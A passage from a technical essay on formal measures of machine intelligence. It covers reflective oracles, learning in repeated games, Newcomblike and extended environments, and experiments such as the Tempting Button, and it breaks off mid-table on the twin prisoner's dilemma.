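Take the payoffs from the earlier table (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one defects), and let each round count for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Suppose a player thinks that the other will either never defect first or start defecting next round. The player has two main options:

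- *Defect now.* This earns 5 now and the equivalent of 9 from all later rounds, for a total of 14.
- *Cooperate until the other defects.* This earns 30 if the other never defects first, and 11.1 if the other defects next round.

Cooperating is better if the player thinks there is at least a 15% chance that the other will never defect first. With other beliefs, it might be best to cooperate for a few rounds and defect just before the other does. All of these plans are in the set. Once somebody has defected, the other player is certain to keep defecting, so it is best to defect too. The two players therefore either cooperate forever or both defect forever from some round on.

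If tit-for-tat is added to the set, the set may no longer contain a player's best response. After a defection, the other player might now be willing to cooperate again, so it can be worth cooperating once to find out. The player gives up 1 in that round but could then earn 3 per round instead of 1. But the set doesn't include a strategy that defects, tests the other player and then decides what to do. Adding that strategy would change what players should believe, and might make yet another strategy the best response.

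The set of all computable strategies has the same weakness. It includes tit-for-tat and the copycat, and it is small enough for a player's beliefs to give every strategy in it a positive probability. Suppose that a best response to such beliefs were computable in matching pennies. Its evader, the strategy that always beats it, would be computable too, and so would have a positive probability. Against the evader, the player would learn to expect a loss in every round. But it would expect to win half the rounds by tossing a coin, so its strategy can't be a best response. Best responses to beliefs about all computable strategies are therefore uncomputable in this game, as AIXI is in general.

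### Why the problem stayed open

John Nachbar showed in papers from 1997 and 2005 that several reasonable requirements conflict. His result covers repeated games in which no single move is always at least as good as the others, and in which knowing the other player's move in advance improves the payoff a player can guarantee. Matching pennies meets both conditions: a fixed choice guarantees only −1, while a player who knows the other's choice can always get 1. As Leike and Wyeth and their colleagues present it, no set of strategies can meet all of these requirements:

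- *Learnability.* Each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- *Caution and symmetry.* If a strategy is in the set, so are simple variations of it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- *Purity.* For every random strategy in the set, there is a deterministic one that only makes moves the random one would make with at least some fixed probability.
- *Consistency.* Each player always has a strategy in the set that is close to a best response.

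The conflict roughly repeats the diagonal argument. Consistency puts a near-best response for the matcher in the set, and purity provides a deterministic version of it. Swapping heads and tails in that version gives the mismatcher an evader. By learnability, the matcher should learn to predict the evader and stop losing, but the evader is constructed to keep beating it. The prisoner's dilemma example avoids the conflict because defecting always gives a higher payoff within a single round, so Nachbar's result doesn't apply to that game.

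Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a different negative result in 2001, for games whose payoffs are changed by small random amounts drawn from a continuous range. A rational player is willing to randomise only if its options have exactly equal expected value. Suppose the matcher gets 1.004 instead of 1 when both play heads. It is then indifferent only if it believes the mismatcher will play heads with probability exactly 2/4.004, or about 49.95%. With random payoffs, the chance that its beliefs produce an exact tie is zero. Both players therefore play deterministically, and if they could predict each other, the one about to lose would switch. Foster and Young conclude that the players almost certainly neither learn to predict each other nor converge to a Nash equilibrium.

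These results rule out certain combinations of assumptions, so a solution can drop one of them. Even so, according to Wyeth and colleagues, it took 22 years to find the first non-trivial set that works. That set relies on reflective oracles, which are devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle.

### Agents with limited computing power

Every agent that anyone can build is computable, and so are its equals. Legg and Hutter's set of environments includes an exact copy of any chess program, along with every stronger chess program. If human behaviour is computable, the set also includes human opponents. Υ itself therefore leaves out equal opponents only for incomputable ideal agents such as AIXI.

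A limited agent can't include an equal opponent in the set of possibilities it considers. Suppose an agent models its surroundings by running every program of up to 20 bits for a million steps. There are about 2 million such programs, so each move takes the agent about 2 trillion steps. A copy of the agent can't finish a move in a million steps, so the agent can't predict the copy by running it. Allowing more steps per program doesn't help, because the agent's own running time grows in proportion.

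Real players don't have to simulate each other exactly. A chess player can often guess an opponent's reply without reproducing the opponent's thoughts, and two limited players may predict each other quite well from their habits. The evader also has the predictor's code and enough time to run it, and an equal opponent would usually have neither.

When players have limited time, the winner can depend on how much time each has relative to the other. Suppose the predictor and the evader each have one minute to simulate the other, and each plays heads if it runs out of time. Both run out of time and play heads, so the predictor wins because their choices match. If the same predictor faces an evader with ten minutes, the evader can simulate the predictor running out of time and playing heads, and then win by playing tails.

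Υ includes this slower evader as one of its computable environments. But an evader's program normally contains the code of the predictor it defeats, so the evader of a capable predictor gets almost no weight. The predictor can lose to that evader every round with hardly any effect on its score.

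## Reflective oracles: a set of environments that contains equals

A set of environments that contains equal opponents has to avoid the diagonal argument, in which the evader runs the predictor and plays the opposite of its prediction. *Reflective Oracles*, by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, gives a way to do this. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that gives programs answers they couldn't compute themselves. The best-known kind determines whether a program will ever stop. Programs with that oracle can predict ordinary programs, but they can't in general predict each other. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle, and it avoids contradictions by answering some of those questions at random.

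### What the oracle must answer

A question consists of a program and a fraction p between 0 and 1: does this program output 1 with probability above p? The program can toss coins and consult the oracle. If it always stops and outputs 0 or 1, three rules apply:

- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle can answer either way, or at random with any odds.

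For a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, the oracle must answer yes at p = 0.2 and no at p = 0.4. Someone who doesn't know the probability can find it by asking about 1/2, then 1/4, then 3/8, and so on, halving the range each time. Ten questions narrow it down to within a thousandth.

Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes below 0.3 and no above 0.5. Between those values either answer is allowed, and the oracle's answers in effect divide the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. Leike and colleagues allow random answers anywhere in the gap. Wyeth and colleagues, in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, require a single cut-off, with yes below it and no above it. Under either rule, the oracle gives every program output probabilities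 that add up to 1.

### A program that does the opposite

Now take a program that asks the oracle about itself. It asks whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. There are three possibilities:

- *It outputs 1 more than half the time.* The oracle must answer yes, so the program always outputs 0, which is a contradiction.
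- *It outputs 1 less than half the time.* The oracle must answer no, so the program always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
- *It outputs 1 exactly half the time.* The oracle is free to answer at random. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, as required.

Only the third is consistent. The probability is one half because the program asks about one half. If it asked about 0.3 instead, it would output 1 with probability 0.3, and the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time.

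In matching pennies, the same loop runs through two programs. The matcher queries the oracle on whether the mismatcher plays heads with probability above one half, and plays heads if the answer is yes. The mismatcher makes the same query about the matcher, and plays tails if the answer is yes. If the mismatcher were more likely to play heads, the matcher would always play heads, so the mismatcher would always play tails, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out the mismatcher being more likely to play tails. The mismatcher must therefore play heads exactly half the time, which is possible only if the matcher does too. This is the game's only equilibrium, and the players reach it with randomness that comes entirely from the oracle. The evader's trick fails because the oracle reveals only the odds of each move, and its random answers to separate queries are independent.

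The same idea works in any game with a finite number of actions. Suppose an agent has two actions and expects payoffs u₀ and u₁ from them, on a scale from 0 to 1. It uses a helper program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, which is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the helper outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. If action 0 earns 1 and action 1 earns 0.75, the helper outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes action 0. The oracle's answer can be random only when the two actions are equally good. With more actions, the agent compares them in pairs.

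The helper's code can refer to other agents of the same kind, whose helpers refer back to the first agent. Running an agent takes only one question to the oracle, so these references don't cause an endless regress. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that when such agents meet in a single game, they play a Nash equilibrium. Each agent treats the others as ordinary parts of its environment, so it needs no special concept of a player.

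### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof is a fixed-point argument. Suppose a table lists, for every possible question, the probability that the oracle answers yes. The table determines how often each program outputs 1, since a call to the oracle works like a coin toss with the listed odds. Under the rules, those output probabilities determine which entries must be 1, which must be 0, and which can be anything. A reflective oracle is a table whose entries meet the requirements derived from it. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such table exists.

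The program that does the opposite shows why the oracle must be able to randomise. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is below one half, the rules require x = 1, and if x is above one half, they require x = 0. Both cases are contradictory, so the only value the rules allow is exactly one half. An oracle that never randomised could only have x = 0 or x = 1.

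This proof doesn't show how to find the table. Leike and colleagues give a search procedure that does:

1. Put all possible questions in a list.
2. For the first k questions, try answer probabilities in multiples of 2^(−k), and check them by running each program for at most k steps.
3. If the answers pass, extend them to k + 1 questions with finer values. If no extension passes, go back and change an earlier choice.

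Each choice can change only finitely many times, so the table eventually settles. The resulting oracle is limit-computable but not computable in the ordinary sense. A program can produce guesses that converge on the right answer, but nobody can tell when the guesses are close enough. The oracle also can't be used to find out whether programs stop, because its random answers hide too much information.

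### From single games to players who learn

The agents in *Reflective Oracles* already know the game and each other's programs, but Leike and colleagues studied agents that have to learn. Their set contains every environment that a program can run with the help of one particular reflective oracle, including all of Legg and Hutter's computable environments. Each agent initially assigns a positive probability to every environment in the set and maximises expected reward, as AIXI does with its smaller set.

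With the oracle, the set already contains the agent that reasons over it, which is not the case when AIXI is simply added to its own set. The agent predicts using a weighted mixture of the predictions of all programs in the set. A program with the oracle can produce this mixture because the oracle assigns the probability that non-stopping programs leave unassigned. The agent then needs only the comparisons described above to choose the best action. The whole agent is therefore a program with access to the oracle, so environments in the set can contain it. If the oracle is limit-computable, the agent is too, unlike AIXI.

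So each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the others. Leike and colleagues show that this doesn't guarantee good play when the agents don't know the game. In their example, two Bayesian players play matching pennies without knowing the rules or that there is another player. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always plays heads, so the matcher wins two-thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by changing strategy if the other kept playing the same way. But because of their dogmatic priors, both expect any deviation to be disastrous, so neither deviates.

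Their solution is Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. The mismatcher would eventually draw a hypothesis in which playing tails is safe, and test it. If all agents use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing within any chosen margin of a best response approaches 1 over time.

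### The 2025 version

Wyeth and colleagues, including Hutter, Leike and Taylor, rebuilt the solution in 2025 around strategies. Their class contains every strategy that a program with the oracle can carry out, which includes all computable strategies. The main step towards a grain of truth is a proof that the class contains a mixture ζ that gives every sequence of actions at least c times the probability that any strategy π in the class gives it, where the constant c > 0 depends only on π. A player who expects an opponent to follow ζ therefore never rules out a strategy in the class. The best response to ζ is also in the class, so this player gives some probability to opponents who reason the same way. Nachbar's impossibility result does not apply because the class violates the purity requirement.

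For known games, Wyeth and colleagues use Kalai and Lehrer's setting of a game repeated forever. Each player expects the others to follow ζ and plays a best response. For any margin ε, their play eventually comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, but only because they all learn. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising, because a Bayesian player never needs to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who has seen an opponent favour rock has good reason to play paper.

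Players again use Thompson sampling when the game is unknown. It can be any computable game, including a single endless one that never repeats, and the players don't need to know at the start that the others exist. The probability that each plays within ε of a best response still approaches 1, and limit-computable strategies are enough for this.

The 2025 paper also corrects the 2016 one. Leike and colleagues had stated that Kalai and Lehrer's result for known games followed immediately from their own result. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the 2016 paper neither constructed the necessary class of strategies nor proved the claim, and it wrongly required all players to know that the others were Bayesian. The new proofs also cover games with more than two actions. The theorem on Thompson sampling now requires computable weights that add up to exactly 1, which excludes the standard simplicity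 weights in Υ, 2^(−K). Those add up to less than 1, which the 2016 paper dismissed as unimportant. The oracle can make up the difference for a Bayesian mixture, but an agent that draws hypotheses according to their weights will sometimes draw nothing if the weights add up to only 0.9.

### A universal score over the larger set

Nothing in the formula for universal intelligence prevents us from using the larger set:

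Υ_O(π) = Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ)

The sum would run over every environment μ that a program with access to the reflective oracle O can run, and w(μ) would be the weight of μ. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines Legg and Hutter's score for any set of environments and any weights, and constructs this larger set in a separate chapter. Nobody appears to have studied the score over the larger set.

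Other researchers have generalised the score differently. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) allows any nonnegative weights but uses only computable environments, as did an early statement of the score in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds environments that respond to what the agent would do.

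Υ_O would fix a definite fault in Υ, which generally leaves out games between copies of its own highest-scoring agent, AIXI. Υ_O would include such games for its own highest-scoring agent. The gain is smaller for agents that people can build, since Υ already includes environments that contain their equals.

### One oracle for everyone

The results assume that all players consult the same oracle. Suppose two players each win 1 if they choose the same side of a coin and nothing if they don't. With one reflective oracle, both play heads, and with another, both play tails. If one player uses the first oracle and the other uses the second, each plays the side it expects the other to play, and both get nothing. They could learn from repeated play, but only if each player's set of environments includes the other's strategy, which it may not if that strategy relies on a different oracle.

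Wyeth and colleagues concede that a shared oracle is hard to justify as a description of real people, but they offer some partial replies. People have limited computing power, so their reasoning about each other has to stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops. An agent that predicts its own behaviour can sensibly use the same oracle for itself and its surroundings. More speculatively, members of one culture or parts of one mind might share something like an oracle. The convergence results should also hold even if the surroundings don't use the oracle, as long as they belong to the set. This helps with computable opponents, which belong to the set whichever oracle we choose, but not with equals of the ideal agent, because those do use an oracle.

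Even if everyone shares an oracle, the score depends on which one it is. Suppose the two players now earn 1 each if both play heads, 1/2 each if both play tails, and nothing if they differ. There are three equilibria: both play heads, both play tails, or each plays heads with probability 1/3, in which case either choice earns 1/3 on average. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every equilibrium of a game like this, some reflective oracle makes their agents play it. The same two programs can therefore earn 1, 1/2 or 1/3 each. Υ already depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine, and Υ_O would also depend on an arbitrary choice of oracle.

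### What equilibrium play earns

Players can reach a Nash equilibrium and still all do badly. In Kalai and Lehrer's prisoner's dilemma example, lasting cooperation and lasting defection are both equilibria, and the players' initial beliefs about each other determine which one they reach. If each player gets 3 per round when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, one pair can end up getting three times as much per round as another pair that is just as good at predicting and responding.

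In matching pennies, playing against a strong opponent can also fail to reveal differences in ability. The ideal agent can't expect to win more than half its rounds against its equal, and a coin tosser would do just as well. The ideal agent has an advantage against weaker opponents with habits it can exploit, but Υ already includes those opponents if they are computable.

### Weights and waiting times

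The larger set does not by itself give peers more weight. Leike and colleagues suggest 2^(−K) as one possible weighting, which favours simple worlds just as Υ does. The ideal agent may have a fairly short program, since it only has to specify the mixture and the comparison of actions, and the oracle does the remaining computation. But as with Υ, this matters only if the program is a few bits long.

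*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests a possible reply. It shows that a preference for simplicity favours worlds with similar agents over worlds with dissimilar ones, because similar agents can share a description, which shortens the world's program. But that framework assigns weights to entire universes, including the agent, whereas Υ assigns them to the environment alone, so the environment's program has to describe any copy of the agent in full. This result also doesn't settle whether worlds with several agents outweigh worlds with none.

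The convergence theorems also don't specify how long convergence takes. If a win in round k earns 2^(−k), as in the copycat example, the first ten rounds provide 99.9% of the possible reward. If two players need 1,000 rounds to learn to predict each other, everything after that is worth at most 2^(−1000). The theorems still hold, because they compare strategies by the rewards that remain, however small. But the score adds up rewards from the beginning, so it would mostly measure how the players do before they can predict each other.

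Slower discounting would help only if the players learned quickly enough, and there is no general bound on how long that takes. Even for the simpler task of predicting a fixed computable sequence, Leike's thesis bounds only the number of errors, and that bound depends on the length of the shortest program for the sequence. If the program is 1,000 bits long and only the first 100 rounds matter, the bound permits an error in every one of them.

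Leike and colleagues point out that agents who learn a game by playing it typically don't find out what the others would do in situations that never arise, however long the game lasts. Two players who have always cooperated may predict each other perfectly without either knowing how the other would respond to a defection.

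## Environments that react to what an agent would do

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company deciding whether its self-driving cars should drive carefully or aggressively. The company picks a style at random each day. Careful days have so many fewer accidents that the longer journeys seem worth it, so the company sells careful cars. Other drivers may then learn, by reading about the cars or meeting them often, that they rarely take risks, and start cutting them off. Journeys would become much longer, and some of the safety benefit would disappear. The trial didn't measure the effect of a reputation for careful driving, because other drivers didn't know which style the cars were using each day.

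Legg and Hutter's environments have the same limitation, because they respond only to the agent's actions. They can include drivers who learn from what the agent's car did yesterday, but not drivers who know what it would do from another source, such as its code or an identical car. For any one car, we could write an environment whose drivers behave as if they had that knowledge. But those drivers would treat every other car as if it were that one, and Υ compares all agents in the same environments.

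### A predictor with two boxes

The standard example of a predicted choice is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both.

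Bell and colleagues use smaller payoffs of 10 for a full opaque box and 5 for the transparent one. If we treat the predictor as part of an ordinary environment with fixed contents, we get the first two rows below. The third row shows the earnings when the predictor fills the box according to the player's policy.

| Environment | One-boxer earns | Two-boxer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box always full | 10 | 15 |
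| Opaque box always empty | 0 | 5 |
| Predictor fills the box | 10 | 5 |

The two-boxer earns 5 more than the one-boxer in both ordinary environments, so it scores higher across those two however we weight them. It earns 5 less in the environment with the predictor.

An ordinary environment can imitate this predictor by waiting for the player's choice before it fills the box. The player can't tell the difference, and Bell and colleagues accept that the usual version of the problem fits an ordinary environment. But this works only because the prediction concerns the action the environment is about to receive. It fails if the prediction concerns the player's odds of making each choice, or what the player would do in another situation.

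In the Death in Damascus problem, for example, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he dies if Death goes to the same city. Death knows the man's policy and chooses each city with the same probability as the man does. If the man stays with probability p and survival is worth 10, his expected reward is 20p(1 − p). That is 0 if he is sure to stay or sure to flee, and 5 if he tosses a fair coin. No ordinary environment with a single choice can produce this result, because in such an environment the expected reward from a coin toss is the average of the rewards for the two actions, so it can't exceed both.

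*Embedded Agency* uses the term "Newcomblike problems" for cases where the environment reacts to what an agent would do, including the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which a player faces a copy of itself. According to the paper, these problems arise because other reasoners in an agent's environment can think about the agent.

### Scoring agents in extended environments

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2022) extend universal intelligence to cover environments that react to what an agent would do. An extended environment takes both the history and the agent as inputs. It can run a copy of the agent on any history, including one that never happened, and base the next observation and reward on what the copy does. The agent needs no changes. Restarting an ordinary environment to test the agent on another path isn't equivalent, because the agent would remember its first attempt.

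Alexander and colleagues' score, Υ_ext, uses the same formula as Υ but sums over all computable extended environments whose total reward always lies between −1 and 1. An environment can depend on what the agent would do after each history, but not on how its code is written, so two programs with identical behaviour get identical responses. The score is defined only for computable, deterministic agents, so AIXI has no Υ_ext unless the reference machine gets an oracle.

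They prove that two agents can behave identically in every ordinary environment and still earn different rewards in an extended one. Suppose the agents can go left or right:

1. The constant agent always goes left. The quirky agent also goes left, except after one particular history in which it has already gone right.
2. That history can't occur, because the quirky agent's first move is always left.
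3. In any ordinary environment, both agents get the same first observation and make the same move, so they get the same response, and so on forever. Their rewards are equal in every ordinary environment, and so is their Υ.
4. One extended environment begins by running a copy of the agent on the impossible history. It pays 1 if the copy goes left and 0 if it goes right, and nothing after that. The constant agent earns 1 and the quirky agent earns 0.

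Alexander and colleagues also get a difference in Υ_ext by choosing a reference machine that gives this environment almost all the weight. The difference might disappear on a less contrived machine, because an environment that rewards going right after the same history takes about as much code, and the two cancel out if they have equal weights.

It can make sense to score what an agent would do in situations that never arise, because other players often care about it. Suppose an attack takes 3 points from the victim, and retaliating takes another 1. If the attack comes regardless, an agent that retaliates loses 4 points and one that doesn't loses 3. If the attacker attacks only agents that wouldn't retaliate, an agent that would retaliate loses nothing, because its plan prevents the attack, while the other agent still loses 3.

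The quirky agent's case is harder to defend because no environment could make that agent go right on its first move, whereas some environment could produce an attack. Game theorists define strategies to cover what a player would do after departing from its own plan, partly because real players make mistakes. A deterministic program that works properly doesn't make such mistakes, and it is hard to see why a peer would care what it would do after one. So this objection applies to some extended environments, but not to the general idea.

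### The Tempting Button

One of Alexander and colleagues' examples, the Tempting Button, involves only situations that could arise. On each turn, the agent enters a room that has a 25% chance of containing a button. If there is a button, the agent earns 1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it. If there isn't, the agent's action makes no difference. Instead, the environment runs a copy of the agent on the same history but with a button in the current room, and the agent earns −1 if the copy pushes it and 1 if it doesn't.

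Always pushing earns an average reward of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, while never pushing earns −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5. So it is best never to push, even though pushing always earns a higher reward in a room with a button and doesn't reduce later rewards.

Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms, Q-learning, DQN, A2C and PPO, five times each for 100,000 turns. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly. An agent that pushes with probability p earns an average reward of 0.5 − p per turn, so its average reward shows how often it pushed.

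| Learner | Average reward per turn | Equivalent rate of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | 99.8% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

All four did worse than an agent that tosses a coin at each button, which averages 0. These were common algorithms at the time, and nobody appears to have published a run with newer agents.

Bell and colleagues had already proved a theorem that explains much of this. It covers value-based learners, such as Q-learning, which estimate the reward for each action and come to prefer the one with the highest estimate. Suppose such a learner keeps trying every action, its estimates become accurate, and it settles on a policy. Every action it still takes must then be the best available, given that policy. Bell and colleagues call such a policy ratifiable. In a room with a button, pushing earns 2 more than not pushing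 under any policy, so a value-based learner can settle only on pushing. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing under any given policy, so the learner can settle only on two-boxing and ends up with 5 instead of 10.

A value-based learner can still do well when its environment predicts its policy. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy, some of these learners come to play each move equally often, which is optimal, while others never settle. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each of the two actions with equal probability. A learner that takes its favourite action except for occasional experiments never does this, so it can't settle on any policy.

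Alexander and colleagues argue that doing well across many extended environments requires self-reflection, meaning that the agent considers what it would do in other situations. The Tempting Button doesn't clearly require it. An agent could push every button for 1,000 turns, leave every button alone for the next 1,000, and compare the totals, which would be about −500 and 500. Earlier work cited by Bell and colleagues usually found that learners that assign values to whole policies in this way settle on the best policy they consider. The four algorithms may have failed because they gave credit to single actions, rather than because they lacked self-reflection.

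### The reality check

Alexander and colleagues also propose a modification called the reality check, which can be applied to any agent. Before each move, the modified agent checks whether it would have taken all the actions in its history. If so, it acts as the original agent would. If not, it repeats its first action forever.

Real histories always pass the check, so the modified agent behaves exactly like the original in practice and has the same Υ. Only simulated copies can freeze, which means repeating their first action forever. The modification can still help in an extended environment such as Ignore Rewards, which rewards an agent for acting as it would if all its past rewards had been zero. Q-learning depends on rewards, so the history with zero rewards eventually contains an action that the copy wouldn't have taken, and the copy freezes. From then on, the environment rewards the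 agent for repeating that first action, which is easy to learn.

Alexander and colleagues tested this by adding rules to CartPole, a standard task in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. The program also had to choose between two joysticks that moved the cart in the same way. One version penalised it for using a different joystick from the one it would have used if all past rewards had been zero. The other penalised it for using a different joystick from the one a copy with half its learning rate would have used. Alexander and colleagues ran DQN and PPO for 10,000 episodes of each version, with and without the reality check, and repeated the experiment ten times. The reality check significantly improved both algorithms' performance in both versions.

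The January 2022 preprint of *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* reports a broader test on 25 small extended environments and their opposites, which have all rewards reversed. The reality check raised PPO's average from 0.07 to 0.33 and DQN's from 0.52 to 0.61, with smaller gains for A2C and Q-learning. But the highest score, 0.76, came from a trivial rule, which is to take the first action that has never led to punishment after the current observation. The reality check lowered that score to 0.71. Alexander and colleagues blame the simplicity of their environments, and they warn in the published paper that simple agents can do well in such environments by luck.

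The modification makes an agent easier to predict in impossible situations, but doesn't help it understand a peer. It has no effect on the Tempting Button, because the copy's history there differs from the real one only in the latest observation and so passes the reality check. Careful drivers and attackers who fear retaliation also predict what an agent would do in situations that could arise, so the check wouldn't help with them either.

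Whether the reality check raises an agent's Υ_ext depends on the reference machine. An environment could punish agents whose copies freeze, and Alexander and colleagues accept that some machines would give such environments most of the weight. They consider these environments contrived but say nobody knows what makes a reference machine natural. Leike and Hutter's result about the choice of machine therefore also applies to Υ_ext.

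### Treating the agent's program as a decision

By 2013, Vanessa Kosoy had proposed a different way to handle predictors. In *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, Kosoy places the agent inside the universe, for example as a program on a computer, and treats the program itself as a decision. A programmer decides which code to give a robot, and in a loose sense evolution decides on human DNA. A program's intelligence is then the quality of the decision to use it, which depends on how we evaluate decisions. Kosoy considers three ways:

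- *Evidential decision theory* looks at universes in which the program appears and asks how well things go there. This gives the program credit for circumstances that make it more likely to appear, even if it didn't cause them.
- *Causal decision theory* inserts the program at a certain moment by "divine intervention", whatever happened before. If a predictor filled the boxes earlier, the insertion can't change what is in them, so this measure favours programs that take both boxes.
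- *Updateless decision theory* asks how much it helps to learn which program the agent runs, for someone who already knows the physics but has limited computing time. With unlimited time, they could deduce the program from the physics. With almost none, they couldn't use the information. Kosoy uses the amount of time at which the information helps most.

The causal measure has the same flaw as the first two rows of the Newcomb table, because it fixes the contents of the boxes before the agent is chosen. Υ_ext avoids this without relying on a decision theory. Its environment can examine whichever agent we put in it, so one-boxing earns more.

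The updateless version defines only the best agent, roughly as the best program for the sort of universe that would produce it. It gives other agents no score, and Kosoy left open whether such a best agent exists. Kosoy's 2014 follow-up, *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, presents a revised measure and lists the separation between agent and world among the most important problems with Legg and Hutter's. Neither version deals with peers, though the original proposal suggests that with several agents, the problem would become a game theory problem, with Nash equilibria to study.

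### A peer who only guesses

An extended environment can run an exact copy of the agent, while a peer usually has to guess what the agent will do. But even a fairly poor guess can change the best policy. Suppose the predictor is right with probability α whichever choice the player makes. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, one-boxing earns 10α on average and two-boxing earns 10(1 − α) + 5, so one-boxing is better if α is above 0.75. With Nozick's original amounts, the threshold is 0.5005.

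*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests an infra-Bayesian agent in this situation. Such an agent can leave some possibilities without probabilities and choose the policy with the best worst case. The opaque box held 10 or nothing and the transparent box held 1, which puts the threshold at 55% accuracy. The agent correctly one-boxed above the threshold and two-boxed below it.

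Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that it "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind. This test is weak evidence for that claim because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, which left it nothing to learn. Any program that calculated the expected reward of each policy would have made the same choices.

Extended environments can easily include an unreliable predictor. For example, the environment could run a copy of the agent and reverse its answer a quarter of the time, although this requires the practical version of the framework, which allows randomness. Bell and colleagues point out that someone who has an agent's code may be unable to work out the exact probabilities of its actions by reading it, but can always estimate them by running the code repeatedly.

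A peer's mistakes probably wouldn't be random, though. It might assume that the agent thinks as it does, or rely too much on the agent's recent moves, and a good player would notice and exploit this. The agent would also be trying to predict the peer. An extended environment can run the agent to the end, but the agent can't do the same to the environment, which gives the environment an advantage no equal would have. If both tried to simulate each other in full, they would get stuck like the predictor and the evader. Extended environments therefore seem a better model of a company that tests an agent's code before dealing with it than of two equals trying to outguess each other.

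### Using the agent as its own opponent

Extended environments can also allow short descriptions of capable opponents. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe found a shortage of intelligent agents in random environments. Alexander (2022) argues in *Extended subdomains* that any fixed set of simple tests, or any simple method of generating them, has the same shortage. For example, the computer-controlled characters in an Atari game follow short scripts, and replacing one with an intelligent player would make the game far more complex.

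The problem also arises outside games. One of Alexander's examples is a test of how well an image classifier learns to predict the labels that another, highly capable classifier would give. This is arguably a social task, since one system has to anticipate another. But the test's description has to include the capable classifier, so no simple set of tests would contain this one.

Alexander's solution is to let the test run a copy of the agent taking it. Testing an agent on "play *Super Breakout* with partner X" requires a separate test for each possible partner, and each test needs the code for both the game and the partner. A single extended test, "play *Super Breakout* with a copy of yourself", can replace them all. Alexander proves that this test is about as complex as the procedure that would build the game for a given partner.

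If the game takes 200 bits to describe and a capable partner takes 5,000, a fixed test takes about 5,200 bits, while the extended test takes only slightly more than 200. This greatly helps someone writing a set of tests by hand, but it helps Υ_ext much less, because a weight of 2^(−200) is still negligible.

Alexander also considers copies fairer than a fixed opponent. It would be arbitrary to judge a Martian by how well it raises a human baby, but reasonable to judge it by how well it raises a Martian one. But people can't take most of these tests, because nobody can run a copy of a person. Alexander notes that even a genetic clone wouldn't be enough, since behavior also depends on a lifetime of experience.

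Alexander answers the objection that playing against a copy of oneself isn't social by pointing out that a copy with different training can behave very differently. For example, a test could give the copy the equivalent of 50 years of random experience before a game of chess. In another example, which takes 10 or 20 lines of code, the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy that trains twice on every round while the agent trains once.

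This reply works better for some games than others. If the agent and the copy train equally in rock-paper-scissors, the game is symmetric, so every agent breaks even on average and the score doesn't measure ability. Extra training for the copy breaks the symmetry but may not make the score more useful. A program that always plays rock and never learns will draw every round against its copy, while a fast learner may lose to a copy that has learned more. Weak agents also get weak opponents, so even a real difference in scores wouldn't show which of two agents would win if they played each other.

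A copy also learns by the same method as the agent, however different its experience. If that method prevents the agent from recognising a bluff, no copy can recognise one either, and extra training won't produce an opponent that exploits this weakness.

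## Playing against a copy or a similar reasoner

An agent that knows it is playing a copy of itself can use its own choice as evidence about its opponent's, which it cannot do with other opponents. The standard example is the twin prisoner's dilemma. Two exact copies of a program play a single round in separate rooms, and each knows that the other is a copy. If the program is deterministic and both copies have the same information, they make the same choice, so each gets 3 if they cooperate or 1 if they defect. Mutual defection is still the only Nash equilibrium.

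Most opponents are not exact copies. Let p be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as oneself, whichever choice that is. Cooperating then earns 3 with probability p and otherwise 0, for an average of 3p. Defecting earns 1 with probability p and otherwise 5, for an average of 5 − 4p. Cooperating has the higher average if p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

| Chance of the same choice | Average if one cooperates | Average if one defects |
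|---|---|---|
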